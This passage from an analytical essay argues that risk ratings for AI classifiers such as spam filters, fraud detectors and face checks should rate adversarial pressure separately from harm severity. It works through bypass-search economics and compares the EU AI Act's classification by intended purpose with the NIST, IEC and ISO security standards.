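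Nearly all of that increase comes from reuse. An adversary who made the same 100,000 attempts but could never repeat a success would expect one success, at a cost of $100. With a reusable bypass, the search and 100,000 uses cost about $200 in total, or about a fifth of a cent per success. A fraud that earns $1 per success would lose money without reuse and be very profitable with it.

A more accurate classifier therefore helps less than its test score suggests. If the developer makes errors ten times rarer, the system makes 5 ordinary errors in five days instead of 50, and an adversary's search costs $1,000 instead of $100. But an adversary who pays that still causes 90,000 errors.

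### When attempts are not independent

Most filters give the same answer to the same input, so sending one message 300,000 times amounts to a single attempt. Small variations on one idea also tend to fail together. The formula therefore overstates the chance of success for an adversary who keeps trying versions of the same idea.

The chance of success also differs from item to item. Suppose an adversary's attempts succeed once in 50,000 tries for half of the items and never for the other half. The average is still one in 100,000, but 300,000 attempts per item would get only about half of the items through, not the 95% that the average would suggest. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a milder version of this in language models' attempts at maths problems and in attempts to make them answer harmful prompts. The formula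 held for each individual problem or prompt, but the average success rate approached 100% much more slowly because a few items had a very low chance of success.

An adversary who must get one particular item through, such as the Christchurch video, may need far more attempts than the average error rate implies. But a spammer willing to sell any of fifty products can concentrate on those whose ads get through most easily.

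When queries have different probabilities of failure, Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one failure in *n* queries as 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). They estimated the rare, high values of *p* by extrapolating from small tests. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The forecasts depend on later queries resembling the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries.

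Feedback can greatly shorten the search. Suppose a disguise has five parts with ten options each, and only one of the 100,000 combinations works. An adversary who tries combinations at random needs 100,000 attempts on average, which costs $100. If the system returns a score that improves whenever one part is right, the adversary can work out the parts one at a time, in at most 50 attempts, for 5 cents. Lowd and Meek's spammer did something similar without a score, by starting from a message that was barely over the spam threshold. The *p* in the formula therefore depends on what the adversary can see as well as on the classifier.

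Feedback affects the value of a second defence too. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor rejects the idea that defenders must remove every weakness, partly because measures such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a small part of the computer, can force attackers to combine several weaknesses. Suppose a second, independent check lets through one item in 100. An adversary who sees only the final result needs ten million attempts on average, costing $10,000. But if the system reveals which check stopped each item, the adversary can get past the first for $100 and the second for another 10 cents, provided that the changes made to pass the second check don't undo those that passed the first.

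Defenders can search for bypasses too, but they have to find the same one the adversary finds. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson imagines software with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year should find one. Anderson gives the defender ten million hours a year and puts the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug at 10%. His figures imply a chance of about 1%, since ten million hours of testing should find only about 10,000 of the million bugs.

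Anderson suggests that a defender might solve this problem with one repair that removes many bugs at once. Facebook did something similar with the many edited versions of the Christchurch video by matching their soundtracks.

### Response time and shared weaknesses

Once adversaries have a bypass, the damage depends on how long they can use it and in how many places. If they achieve *s* successes a day against each deployment, each success does harm *h*, the defender needs *T* days to notice and close the bypass, and *N* deployments share the weakness, then:

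- total loss = *h* × *s* × *T* × *N*

The bypass above succeeds 18,000 times a day. A defender who closes it after one day suffers 18,000 errors, and one who takes thirty days suffers 540,000. If forty companies run the same filter and each faces the same attack for five days, the total is 3.6 million errors. The search still costs $100, because the adversary needs to find the bypass only once.

*How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) applies this reasoning to software that many organisations install. A thief compares the cost of breaking in with the total they could steal by using the same weakness against everyone who has the software. An organisation is therefore not necessarily safe just because breaking in would cost more than a thief could steal there.

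Schechter and Smith calculate what a weakness is worth to a thief who robs one victim after another. Let *s* now be the probability that a theft succeeds, *L* the loot, *q* the probability of conviction, *F* the penalty in dollars, and *d* the probability that a theft exposes the weakness and leads to its repair. With an unlimited supply of equally attractive victims, the weakness is worth:

- (*sL* − *qF*) / *d*

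Suppose 90% of attempted thefts succeed and bring in $1,000 each, 1% lead to a penalty worth $20,000, and 5% expose the weakness. The weakness is then worth $14,000 to the thief. If victims share what they learn and double the chance of exposure to 10%, its value falls to $7,000, even though no theft has become harder. Halving the success rate instead would reduce it to $5,000.

A thief who attacks many victims at once can finish before anybody repairs the weakness. Oest and colleagues (2020) monitored phishing for a year and recorded 4.8 million victims visiting phishing pages. The average campaign lasted 21 hours from its start to its last victim. An email provider that took a day to respond would have been too late to stop a campaign of that length.

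### Does risk already include the adversary?

A risk analyst could accept this arithmetic and still see no need for a separate rating, because the probability can include attacks, as it does for Raff and colleagues. Some analysts have defended this approach for terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security used the formula "threat × vulnerability × consequence" to set priorities for protecting American infrastructure from terrorists, where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the resulting loss. Supporters of the formula maintained that estimating these probabilities is not fundamentally different from estimating those of natural disasters or engineering failures.

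The objection's arithmetic is correct, but the rate of attack, unlike the rate of smudged forms, depends partly on the defence. According to *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021), multiplying probability by harm may be acceptable in engineering, but when an intelligent adversary observes the defender's decisions, the probability must be conditional on them.

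A criminal group that expects to make $500 from a bypass will try to find one if the search costs $100. If the defender limits free accounts and this raises the cost of each attempt to one cent, the search costs $1,000 and the group stays away. After a year without attacks, the defender might conclude that the limits are unnecessary and remove them. But the group stayed away because of the limits, so removing them would make the search profitable again.

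Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argues that the formula's three numbers are subjective and ambiguous, and that it doesn't adjust for correlations between them. Such correlations are likely wherever adversaries choose their targets, since they prefer systems that are both valuable and easy to defeat. Cox also argues that analysts make mistakes when they guess the probability of an attack instead of modelling how attackers pursue their goals and learn from experience.

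An invented example from Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, shows how a complete and accurate record can point to the wrong defence. A defender can afford to strengthen protection against one of two kinds of attack, A or B, and knows how often each has succeeded. The attackers also know which attacks their elite members carried out:

| Attackers | Successful A attacks | Successful B attacks |
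| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

B is easier than A for both groups. A looks more dangerous in the first row only because elite attackers mostly chose it, so a defender who sees only that row will strengthen protection against A. If this pushes attackers towards B, each group's success rate will roughly double. A company that ranks bypasses by how often they have worked could make the same mistake, because its figures partly reflect which ones skilled adversaries chose.

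Brown and Cox also show why it matters whether an attacker can test a plan first. Attack A would succeed with probability 30% and attack B with probability 60%, and the attacker can attempt only one. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can spend everything on B, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or divide the money, which cuts deaths at either target to 200,000. An attacker who cannot test anything chooses B. One who can find out beforehand whether B would work switches to A if it wouldn't. The expected deaths are:

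| Defence | Attacker cannot test B | Attacker can test B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Money divided | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The possible harm and the defender's estimates of success are the same in both columns, but the better defence differs. An assessor who doesn't ask about the attacker's access could easily recommend the wrong defence.

These examples show that past frequencies can mislead, but not that they usually do. Terrorist attacks are rare, but spammers send millions of messages a day, so yesterday's rate of spam is probably a good guide to tomorrow's. Last year's British card fraud was also a fair guide to this year's. Past frequencies become much less reliable when the defence or the potential gain changes, as happens when a company releases a new system or replaces its defences. British banks could not have predicted from figures on stolen cards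 how much their customers would lose to fake investment firms.

### Modelling the attacker's choice

Analysts can respond to the objection by modelling the attacker. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, combined statistical risk analysis with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. Game theory usually assumes that each side knows much about the other's aims and beliefs. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, consider this unrealistic in areas such as cybersecurity, where adversaries hide that information. Adversarial risk analysis instead takes the defender's point of view and treats whatever the defender doesn't know about the attacker as uncertain.

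The analyst starts with one defence and imagines many possible attackers with different aims, beliefs and resources, then works out which response to that defence would best serve each attacker's aims. The analyst treats the share of attackers who choose a particular attack as its probability and uses this to calculate the expected loss. The analyst then repeats the process for other defences and picks the best.

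Suppose a defender thinks a bypass could be worth anything from nothing to $1,000 to an adversary, with every value equally likely. If searching for a bypass costs $100, there is about a 90% chance that the adversary will find it worthwhile. If a limit on accounts raises that cost to $500, the chance falls to about 50%. A bypass costs the defender $10,000, so the limit lowers the expected loss from $9,000 to $5,000 and is worth up to $4,000.

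This combines everything into one probability again, which changes with the defence, as it should. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model an attacker's future information, but object to analyses that leave it out. An assessor with a good model of this kind would not need a separate rating of adversarial pressure to calculate the risk.

But building the model requires much of the same information as the rating. Banks and colleagues begin with the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, which correspond roughly to motivation, access and skill. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) treats unintentional threats as chance events and attacks as an adversary's decisions, so an analyst using it still has to ask at the start whether an adversary exists.

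Most owners of AI systems will never build such a model. Banks and colleagues write that the probability of each attack is the hardest quantity to obtain, and that every method they describe takes "significant effort". The owner of a small model that will be replaced next month is unlikely to make that effort. With a separate rating, the owner would at least know that a test score may not last, and that monitoring and quick repairs may be worth more than a slightly more accurate model.

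Such a rating would share some of the faults that Cox found in the product formula, especially subjectivity. Brown and Cox cite research in which experts' forecasts of the actions of other countries and political leaders were slightly less useful than random guesses. A rating that depended on guessing adversaries' intentions might be no better. Assessors could more easily check what attackers would gain from a successful attack, whether outsiders can test the system, and how many attempts their resources would allow.

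Multiplying a pressure score by a severity score would bring back the formula's other faults. A system rated four for pressure and two for severity would get the same score as one rated two and four, although the first may need someone on call every day and the second a more careful test before launch. If the attacker's information is unknown, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst plausible result is least bad. In their example, that means dividing the money, which keeps expected deaths to at most 144,000, compared with 180,000 if all of it goes to B.

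### Where the four cases differ

The same arithmetic gives quite different results in the four fields, because adversaries pay different prices for failure and learn different things from it:

| Field | Cost of a failed attempt | What the adversary learns | How the defender learns of a bypass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam | A fraction of a cent | Whether a message reached a test account | Recipients report it, often the same day |
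| Payment fraud | Possibly a stolen card | Whether the payment went through | Cardholders complain, often weeks later |
| Content moderation | A post, sometimes an account | Whether the post is still up, and often why not | Users report it, if they object to it |
| Malware | Very little if the author tests privately | Whether a copy of the detector flags the file | Victims or analysts notice, sometimes never |

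Spam fits the model best, because each attempt costs very little and one bypass can work on many accounts. Card thieves face much higher costs. If each failed attempt cost $10 in lost cards, a blind search for an error with a probability of one in 100,000 would cost about a million dollars on average. Few thieves would pay that to defeat a fraud model. This may be one reason Dal Pozzolo and colleagues saw no sudden collapse, and why many criminals deceive the cardholder instead.

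Money is often not the main motive for evading content moderation. The people who kept re-editing the Christchurch video had nothing to sell, so a defender could not have predicted how long they would persist by comparing their costs with their earnings. Moderators also see many posts and videos altered by people who aren't trying to evade anything, whereas the use of a stolen card is almost always deliberate.

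Malware authors can run a copy of a detector on their own computers and search for a bypass there, where the vendor can't see, limit or learn from their attempts. The vendor may first hear of a bypass when attackers are already using it, and by then the same detector may be running on millions of machines.

The strength of the evidence also varies. Malware researchers have the longest and most detailed measurements of decline, but these are only weak evidence that adversaries caused it. Experiments with spam filters show much more directly that adversaries can cause a decline, although the researchers played the spammers themselves. The best evidence about real adversaries is the contrast Facebook found between phishing and chain letters.

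## The EU AI Act: classification by intended purpose

People work hard to defeat spam filters, payment fraud detectors, moderation tools and malware scanners, yet the European Union's AI Act does not normally classify any of them as high-risk. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it gave spam filters as an example of minimal risk. The Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, requires the output of some others (such as deepfake generators) to be disclosed as artificial, and places very few requirements on the rest. General-purpose models have their own rules.

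### Regulated products and listed uses

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product rule applies to AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale, as with the software in a surgical robot. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area count, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who is eligible for a public benefit.

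The product rule is almost purely a measure of harm severity. A component qualifies if its purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. An AI system that controls a lift's doors would qualify whether the most likely cause of failure was dust, a wiring fault or sabotage.

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026 only one of the planned standards, on quality management, had come out, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to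 date.

A system already on the market when the requirements start to apply has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed. The exemption suits a system like the benefit agency's form reader, which can stay the same for years. But the owner of a heavily attacked system has to keep changing it, and a repair big enough to count as a significant change would end the exemption just when the owner needed to act quickly.

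### Eleven criteria for adding a use

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the eight areas, and only if a new use is at least as risky as those already listed. It could not add spam filtering, however heavy the attacks, because email belongs to none of the areas. Article 7(2), whose current text appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, gives eleven criteria for judging the risk:

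| Criterion | What the Commission must consider |
| --- | --- |
| (a) Purpose | What the provider intends the system for |
| (b) Extent of use | How widely people use it, or are likely to |
| (c) Data | What kind of data it processes and how much, especially sensitive personal data |
| (d) Autonomy | How far it acts alone, and whether a person can override it |
| (e) Past harm | Harm it has already caused, or significant concerns that harm is likely |
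| (f) Potential harm | How intense the harm could be, and how many people it could affect |
| (g) Dependence | Whether the people affected can opt out |
| (h) Vulnerability | Whether they are in a weak position compared with whoever uses the system |
| (i) Reversibility | How easily someone can correct the outcome |
| (j) Benefit | How large and how likely the benefits are |
| (k) Other law | Whether EU law already provides redress or prevents the risk |

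None of the criteria covers whether anyone would gain from defeating the system, what skill and access they would need, or how many attempts they could make. Some criteria do cover things that attract adversaries, such as wide use, which makes a bypass more valuable, and sensitive data, which is worth stealing. But two systems with the same number of users and equally sensitive data would rate the same on those criteria even if only one had adversaries.

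The objection that probability already includes attacks applies here too. The European Commission's first annual review of the Act's lists, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), notes that the Act's preamble calls for considering both the severity of possible harm and its probability, and that the Commission has some discretion in applying the criteria. Criterion (e) is the obvious place to consider attacks because it covers past harm and concerns about likely harm. However, its examples of evidence are reports and documented allegations, which a new system doesn't have, and an older system may have a good record only because its defences have kept adversaries away.

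Two decisions in the review show how the Commission applies the criteria. A member state suggested adding AI systems that public authorities use to grant permits, for instance for firearms or explosives. Anyone who wants explosives for a crime has an obvious reason to deceive such a system. The Commission found little evidence that these uses deserved high-risk status and decided to keep monitoring them. It also judged AI cameras that detect traffic offences to be less risky than the law enforcement uses already on the list, mainly because the consequences of an administrative offence are less intrusive than those of a crime. That reasoning does not depend on how many drivers try to evade the cameras, for example by hiding their number plates.

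### What the provider says the system is for

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), "the only relevant determinant" of high-risk status under Annex III is whether this purpose includes a listed use. The phrase comes from a passage explaining that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by having a person approve each decision. Because intended purpose is the only determinant, classification also does not depend on how much adversarial pressure a system faces.

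A provider can exempt a system that has a listed use if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decisions, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. A system that profiles people can never be exempted on these grounds. According to the draft, nobody has to assess separately whether a system that meets one of these conditions poses a risk of harm.

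The benefit agency's form reader and face check would probably both avoid high-risk status if the agency bought them separately. Deciding who is eligible for benefits is a listed use, but the form reader turns scanned forms into data, which is a narrow procedural task. The face check only confirms that people are who they claim to be, and Annex III excludes biometric systems that do only that. If the agency built both into one system for deciding claims, the combination could count as a single high-risk system under the guidelines. The two might also be classified differently if one influenced decisions more than the other. The attacks on the face check would not affect the classification in any of these cases.

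The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses that the provider did not intend but could have expected. The draft guidelines describe such misuse as "by definition, a use outside the intended purpose", so it normally has no effect on classification. Providers of high-risk systems have to consider it later, when they manage the system's risks. It is not clear that evasion counts as misuse, because when an impostor in a mask sits down in front of the camera, the agency is still using its face check as the provider intended.

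The Commission did plan for evasion by one group, providers. A provider cannot avoid high-risk status by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, or by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while advertising them. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out the listed uses, the system is high-risk.

The Commission released these guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. It later extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. No final version appears to have come out by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give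 an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### Heavily attacked uses that the Act leaves out

Annex III and the Act's preamble exclude several uses that closely resemble listed ones. People have strong reasons to defeat every one of them:

| Excluded use | Similar listed use | Who gains from defeating the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting financial fraud | Credit scoring | Fraudsters |
| Confirming that people are who they claim to be | Remote biometric identification | Impostors |
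| Biometric systems used solely for cybersecurity or data protection | Other biometric uses | Intruders |
| Verifying travel documents | Identifying people at borders | Travellers with forged papers |
| Components used solely for cybersecurity | Safety components of critical infrastructure | Intruders and saboteurs |

The two cybersecurity exclusions appear only in the preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them as the articles do. The exclusion for fraud detection is an exception to the entry on credit scoring. A detector for stolen cards doesn't score anyone's credit, so Annex III would not cover it even without the exclusion.

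AI systems that private companies use to detect crime can also fall outside the list. Law enforcement is one of the eight areas, but it covers only public authorities and those acting on their behalf. The European Commission's draft gives the example of an accounting firm that is legally required to detect money laundering and uses AI to do so. The firm acts on its own behalf, so its system is not high-risk as a law enforcement tool, although money launderers will try as hard to evade it as they would a police system.

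Fraud detection can be high-risk when the suspect is claiming a public benefit. The Commission's review lists one such case among the incidents that Annex III probably already covers. An algorithm flagged people receiving housing benefit for fraud, which led to unnecessary investigations and violations of their rights. Banks and benefit offices both face fraudsters who adapt, but the Act treats their detectors differently because people wrongly flagged by a benefit office may depend on the benefit for their rent.

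### Why the legislators chose purpose

The European Commission's web page *AI Act* explains that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was treated unfairly in, say, a job application or a claim for benefits. This concern naturally raises the questions of who is affected, how badly, and whether they can object. The law's preamble justifies excluding identity verification in the same way. Checking one person who has stepped up to a camera probably affects their rights much less than scanning a crowd of people who are not taking part.

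The legislators could also rely on existing laws. Fraud and hacking were already crimes, and banks had to authenticate their customers. Repeating those rules in the AI Act would have added paperwork without prohibiting anything new.

Intended purpose is also easy to apply. A provider has to classify its system before selling it, and by then it knows what the system is for. It may know little about who will attack the system, and adversarial pressure can change within months, as it did when police and several companies disrupted the phishing service Tycoon2FA. If a system's legal class changed whenever its adversaries did, companies would find it very hard to comply.

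The exclusions may also help defenders. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on most kinds of Annex III system significantly harms them. If that right covered fraud detection, a bank might have to tell a fraudster how it detected him. But the exclusion also denies this right to a customer whose account the bank wrongly blocked, so that customer too must rely on other laws for an explanation.

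These are good reasons not to apply rules designed for hiring software to fraud detectors, but fraud detectors may still need rules about attackers. The Act has a single scale for AI systems, so it has no suitable place for a system that needs strong protection against attack but should not have to be explained in detail.

### Article 15 applies only after classification

A defender of the Act could answer that it already deals with attackers. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidential data. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation also lists vulnerability to third-party attacks among the risks that the requirements address.

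A provider classifies a system by comparing its purpose with the Act's list of high-risk uses and then checking the exemptions. Article 15 applies only if the system turns out to be high-risk, so it has no influence on the classification. It does not apply to a face check that only verifies identity, even if thousands of impostors attack the check every month.

For high-risk systems, Article 15 provides much of what advocates of a separate rating want. It requires security measures to suit the circumstances and the risks, so a provider must have some idea of who might attack and how. For example, the maker of software that ranks job applicants should expect some of them to hide keywords in their CVs in white text. The maker of software that predicts water pressure for a utility has different, and perhaps fewer, adversaries to consider.

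Providers must also tell their customers what level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to expect. The Act doesn't require them to measure time-to-bypass or response time, although they could report both and include them in their plans for monitoring systems after sale. The Commission must publish guidance on those plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

Some systems outside the high-risk class have security duties under other laws, such as the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements whatever their class under the AI Act. A high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of that law also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Meeting those conditions may help less against evasion than against hacking, because a face check can accept a mask even when its software has no flaws.

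The legislators could have applied Article 15, without the other high-risk requirements, to systems that people have strong reasons to attack. But they would have needed a way to identify such systems, and the criteria in Article 7(2) do not provide one.

### The Commission's review of 3,791 incidents

For its annual review, the European Commission examined 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. They came from a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which uses AI to collect incidents mainly from news reports. The Commission sorted them by which part of the AI Act, if any, was likely to cover them:

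- Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as those on copyright and privacy.
- About 10% probably came under the product rules, and mainly concerned medical devices and self-driving vehicles.
- Some concerned deepfakes without proper labels, and others described risks that had not yet caused harm.
- About 30%, or roughly 1,140 incidents, received a closer look. Around two-thirds of these involved practices that the Act bans or that might deserve a ban, and the rest probably belonged to the areas in Annex III.

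None of the categories separates accidental failures from successful attacks. Successful attacks are probably also rare in the database, because few banks would disclose that a fraud detector had missed a fraudulent payment and few newspapers would report it. A bypass that researchers had found but no criminal had used yet would probably have gone into the category of hypothetical risks, which the Commission did not analyse further.

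The Commission acknowledges that the database is incomplete, that many of the incidents happened outside Europe and that the summaries were often too short to classify properly. Most of the member states it consulted thought it was too early to change either list because the high-risk rules did not yet apply.

Criminals appear in the review mostly as users of AI. The incidents that worried the Commission most involved sexual deepfakes, scams and political disinformation. In these cases the AI system usually does what its user wants, and the victim is another person. One member state suggested banning AI systems meant for developing or distributing malware. The Commission thought existing laws on cybersecurity and cybercrime covered the danger well enough, but said it would keep monitoring it.

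A wave of deepfake scams shows that criminals find AI useful, but it doesn't show that they can defeat it. Someone who generates a fake face to open a bank account is both misusing an image generator and attacking the bank's identity check. An assessor would need to record the misuse as a risk of the generator and the attack as adversarial pressure on the identity check.

### Nine malicious uses of AI

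Real Instituto Elcano's *Risk without borders*, an analysis by a Spanish think tank, makes the same distinction. Elcano calls the deliberate use of AI to cause harm "malicious use", and the exploitation of weaknesses in AI systems "malicious abuse". It examined how well the AI Act covers nine risks of malicious use:

| Coverage by the Act | Risks |
| --- | --- |
| None, or only incidental | Biological and chemical weapons; AI agents that people deliberately release with destructive goals; autonomous weapons; concentration of power |
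| Partial or indirect | Disinformation and persuasion; fake and abusive content; fraud and scams; cyberattacks |
| Extensive | State surveillance and oppression |

Elcano attributes most of the gaps to deliberate choices. The Act excludes military uses because defence is a matter for the member states, and it leaves bioweapons, scams and hacking largely to laws that already prohibit them. Elcano considers this sensible within Europe, but objects that other countries cannot get the same protection by copying the AI Act alone, because they would also need the EU's other laws. This is a demanding standard, since a law could work well at home without meeting it.

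Elcano found that the Act does more to protect high-risk systems from cyberattacks than to stop people from attacking others with AI. That is a fair description of Article 15, but many of the most heavily attacked systems are not high-risk and so fall outside it. The finding therefore doesn't show that the Act has attacks on AI under control.

Elcano also doubts that criminal law is enough, because AI makes crime easier and more rewarding, which weakens the threat of prosecution. The same reasoning applies to attacks on AI systems. A fraudster who can generate a hundred fake faces in an afternoon can attack an identity check many more times than one who makes masks by hand, and each attempt is no more likely to lead to prison.

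### A ban that takes circumvention into account

An amendment of July 2026 closed one of the gaps that Elcano had found. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems that providers design for this purpose, but it can also cover systems with an innocent purpose. A provider may not sell a system if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, unless the provider has adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. When judging the safeguards, the provider must consider foreseeable misuse, and the preamble includes foreseeable ways of circumventing the safeguards.

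The text contains several ideas from security engineering, though not its vocabulary. Security engineers would call an outcome that users can reproduce by getting past the safeguards a bypass. The condition about technical modification sets a limit on the skill a user needs. The duty to correct reported misuse requires the provider to respond to bypasses, although the ban sets no deadline.

The test's scope still depends on harm severity, since the legislators adopted it only for two extremely harmful kinds of material. But while intended purpose determines whether a system falls under Annex III, it isn't enough to determine whether this ban applies. If two photo editors have the same stated purpose, the ban may apply only to the one whose safeguards users can easily bypass.

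## Security standards that rate the attacker separately

The AI Act rates AI systems on a single scale, but engineers who protect computer networks, factories and cars often rate attackers on a separate scale. Several of their standards then combine that rating with harm severity.

### NIST's scales for attackers and accidents

An assessor who follows NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, written for US federal computer systems, rates each attacker from very low to very high on three scales:

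- **Capability** covers expertise, resources and opportunities to attack.
- **Intent** covers what the attacker wants to do to the organisation, and how much they care about staying hidden.
- **Targeting** runs from attackers who pick nobody in particular to those who study specific employees or suppliers.

Accidents, equipment failures and natural disasters get one rating instead, for how many of the organisation's systems they would affect.

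The assessor also estimates likelihood differently for accidents and attacks. For accidents, likelihood is based on frequency, and "very high" means almost certain or more than 100 times a year. For attacks, the assessor judges whether the attacker would try, allowing for deterrence and for attackers who switch targets. Attackers who know that an attack is beyond their skill, for instance, probably won't start it. This partly answers Brown and Cox's complaint that analysts ignore what attackers know.

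But the guide then combines the likelihood that an event happens with the likelihood that it does harm, which can hide the difference. Suppose impostors are almost certain to try the benefit agency's face check, and the form reader misreads more than 100 forms a year. Both events then have a "very high" likelihood of happening. If each is somewhat likely to do harm when it happens, NIST's example matrix gives both an overall likelihood of "high". The agency's security staff could still see which system had impostors, because the guide has separate templates for recording adversarial and other risks, but a manager who received only the overall level could not.

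Instead of using the matrix, an organisation may also take the higher of the two likelihoods, the lower, or a weighted average, provided that it states its rule. If the scores are 10 and 2, the result is 10, 2 or, with equal weights, 6.

The intent scale suits network intruders better than people who fool classifiers. Its top level describes someone who wants to cripple an organisation's core work from inside its systems. The man who used wigs to get past ID.me wanted money and didn't need to break in, so he would score low however determined he was. Organisations are allowed to adapt the scales, and the owner of an AI system would have to adapt them.

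In *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart describe a method developed at the research organisation MITRE. An organisation rates its adversary's capability, intent and targeting, then sets its level of preparedness to match. They acknowledge that many adversaries rate higher on some of these than on others, so an organisation facing a skilled group with no particular interest in it still has to decide how much that skill matters.

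### Safety levels and security levels in factories

Industrial engineers use two separate standards. IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems, starts from how much a safety function has to reduce a risk. Suppose a chemical tank would overfill dangerously once every 10 years without protection, and its owner will accept one such accident in 5,000 years. The automatic shut-off has to make the accident 500 times rarer, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times the plant needs it. That puts it at safety level 2. IEC 62443, for the security of industrial control systems, defines its levels by the attacker:

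| Level | IEC 61508: how often the safety function may fail when needed | IEC 62443: what the system should withstand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | Attackers with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources, specialist skills and moderate motivation |
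| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Attackers with sophisticated means, extensive resources, specialist skills and high motivation |

A high level on one scale implies nothing about the level on the other. In 2017, intruders put malware on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were certified to safety level 3, which covered their own failures but not deliberate reprogramming. The plant discovered the intrusion after the intruders accidentally triggered a shutdown.

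The two standards overlap. IEC 61508 calls for a security analysis where deliberate interference is reasonably foreseeable, and a company using IEC 62443 considers the consequences of an attack when it chooses a target security level for each part of a plant. The security level describes an attacker, but harm severity influences which attacker the company prepares for.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains why failure rates don't suit software. Hardware parts wear out at random, at rates engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, because they come from the design and recur until someone changes it. Developers therefore use increasingly rigorous methods to reach a safety level. Many of these methods don't work for machine learning, where the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns. A bypass is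 a systematic failure that an adversary has learned to trigger, so an average failure rate is of little use in assessing it.

### One steering unit under two car standards

Car makers assess many components twice. One assessment follows ISO 26262, the safety standard. For an electric steering unit that might turn the wheels without the driver's input, engineers ask how severe the injuries could be, how much of the time the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and whether the driver could keep control. A sudden turn at speed could kill, cars spend much of their time at speed, and few drivers could recover, so the unit gets the highest rating, D.

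ISO/SAE 21434, the security standard, asks how bad the impact of an attack would be and how feasible the attack is. One method gives points for each thing the attacker needs, and more points mean a harder attack. The ratings below are invented, but the points and the final risk values follow examples in the standard's annexes. They describe an attack over the car's mobile connection, before and after somebody publishes a tool for it:

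| What the attacker needs | Before publication | After publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | A day or less: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the unit | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 26 | 3 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High |
| Risk value, with severe impact | 2 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

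The steering unit and its safety rating of D are the same in both columns. Only the attacker's task has changed, because anyone reasonably competent can now use work that took one expert six months.

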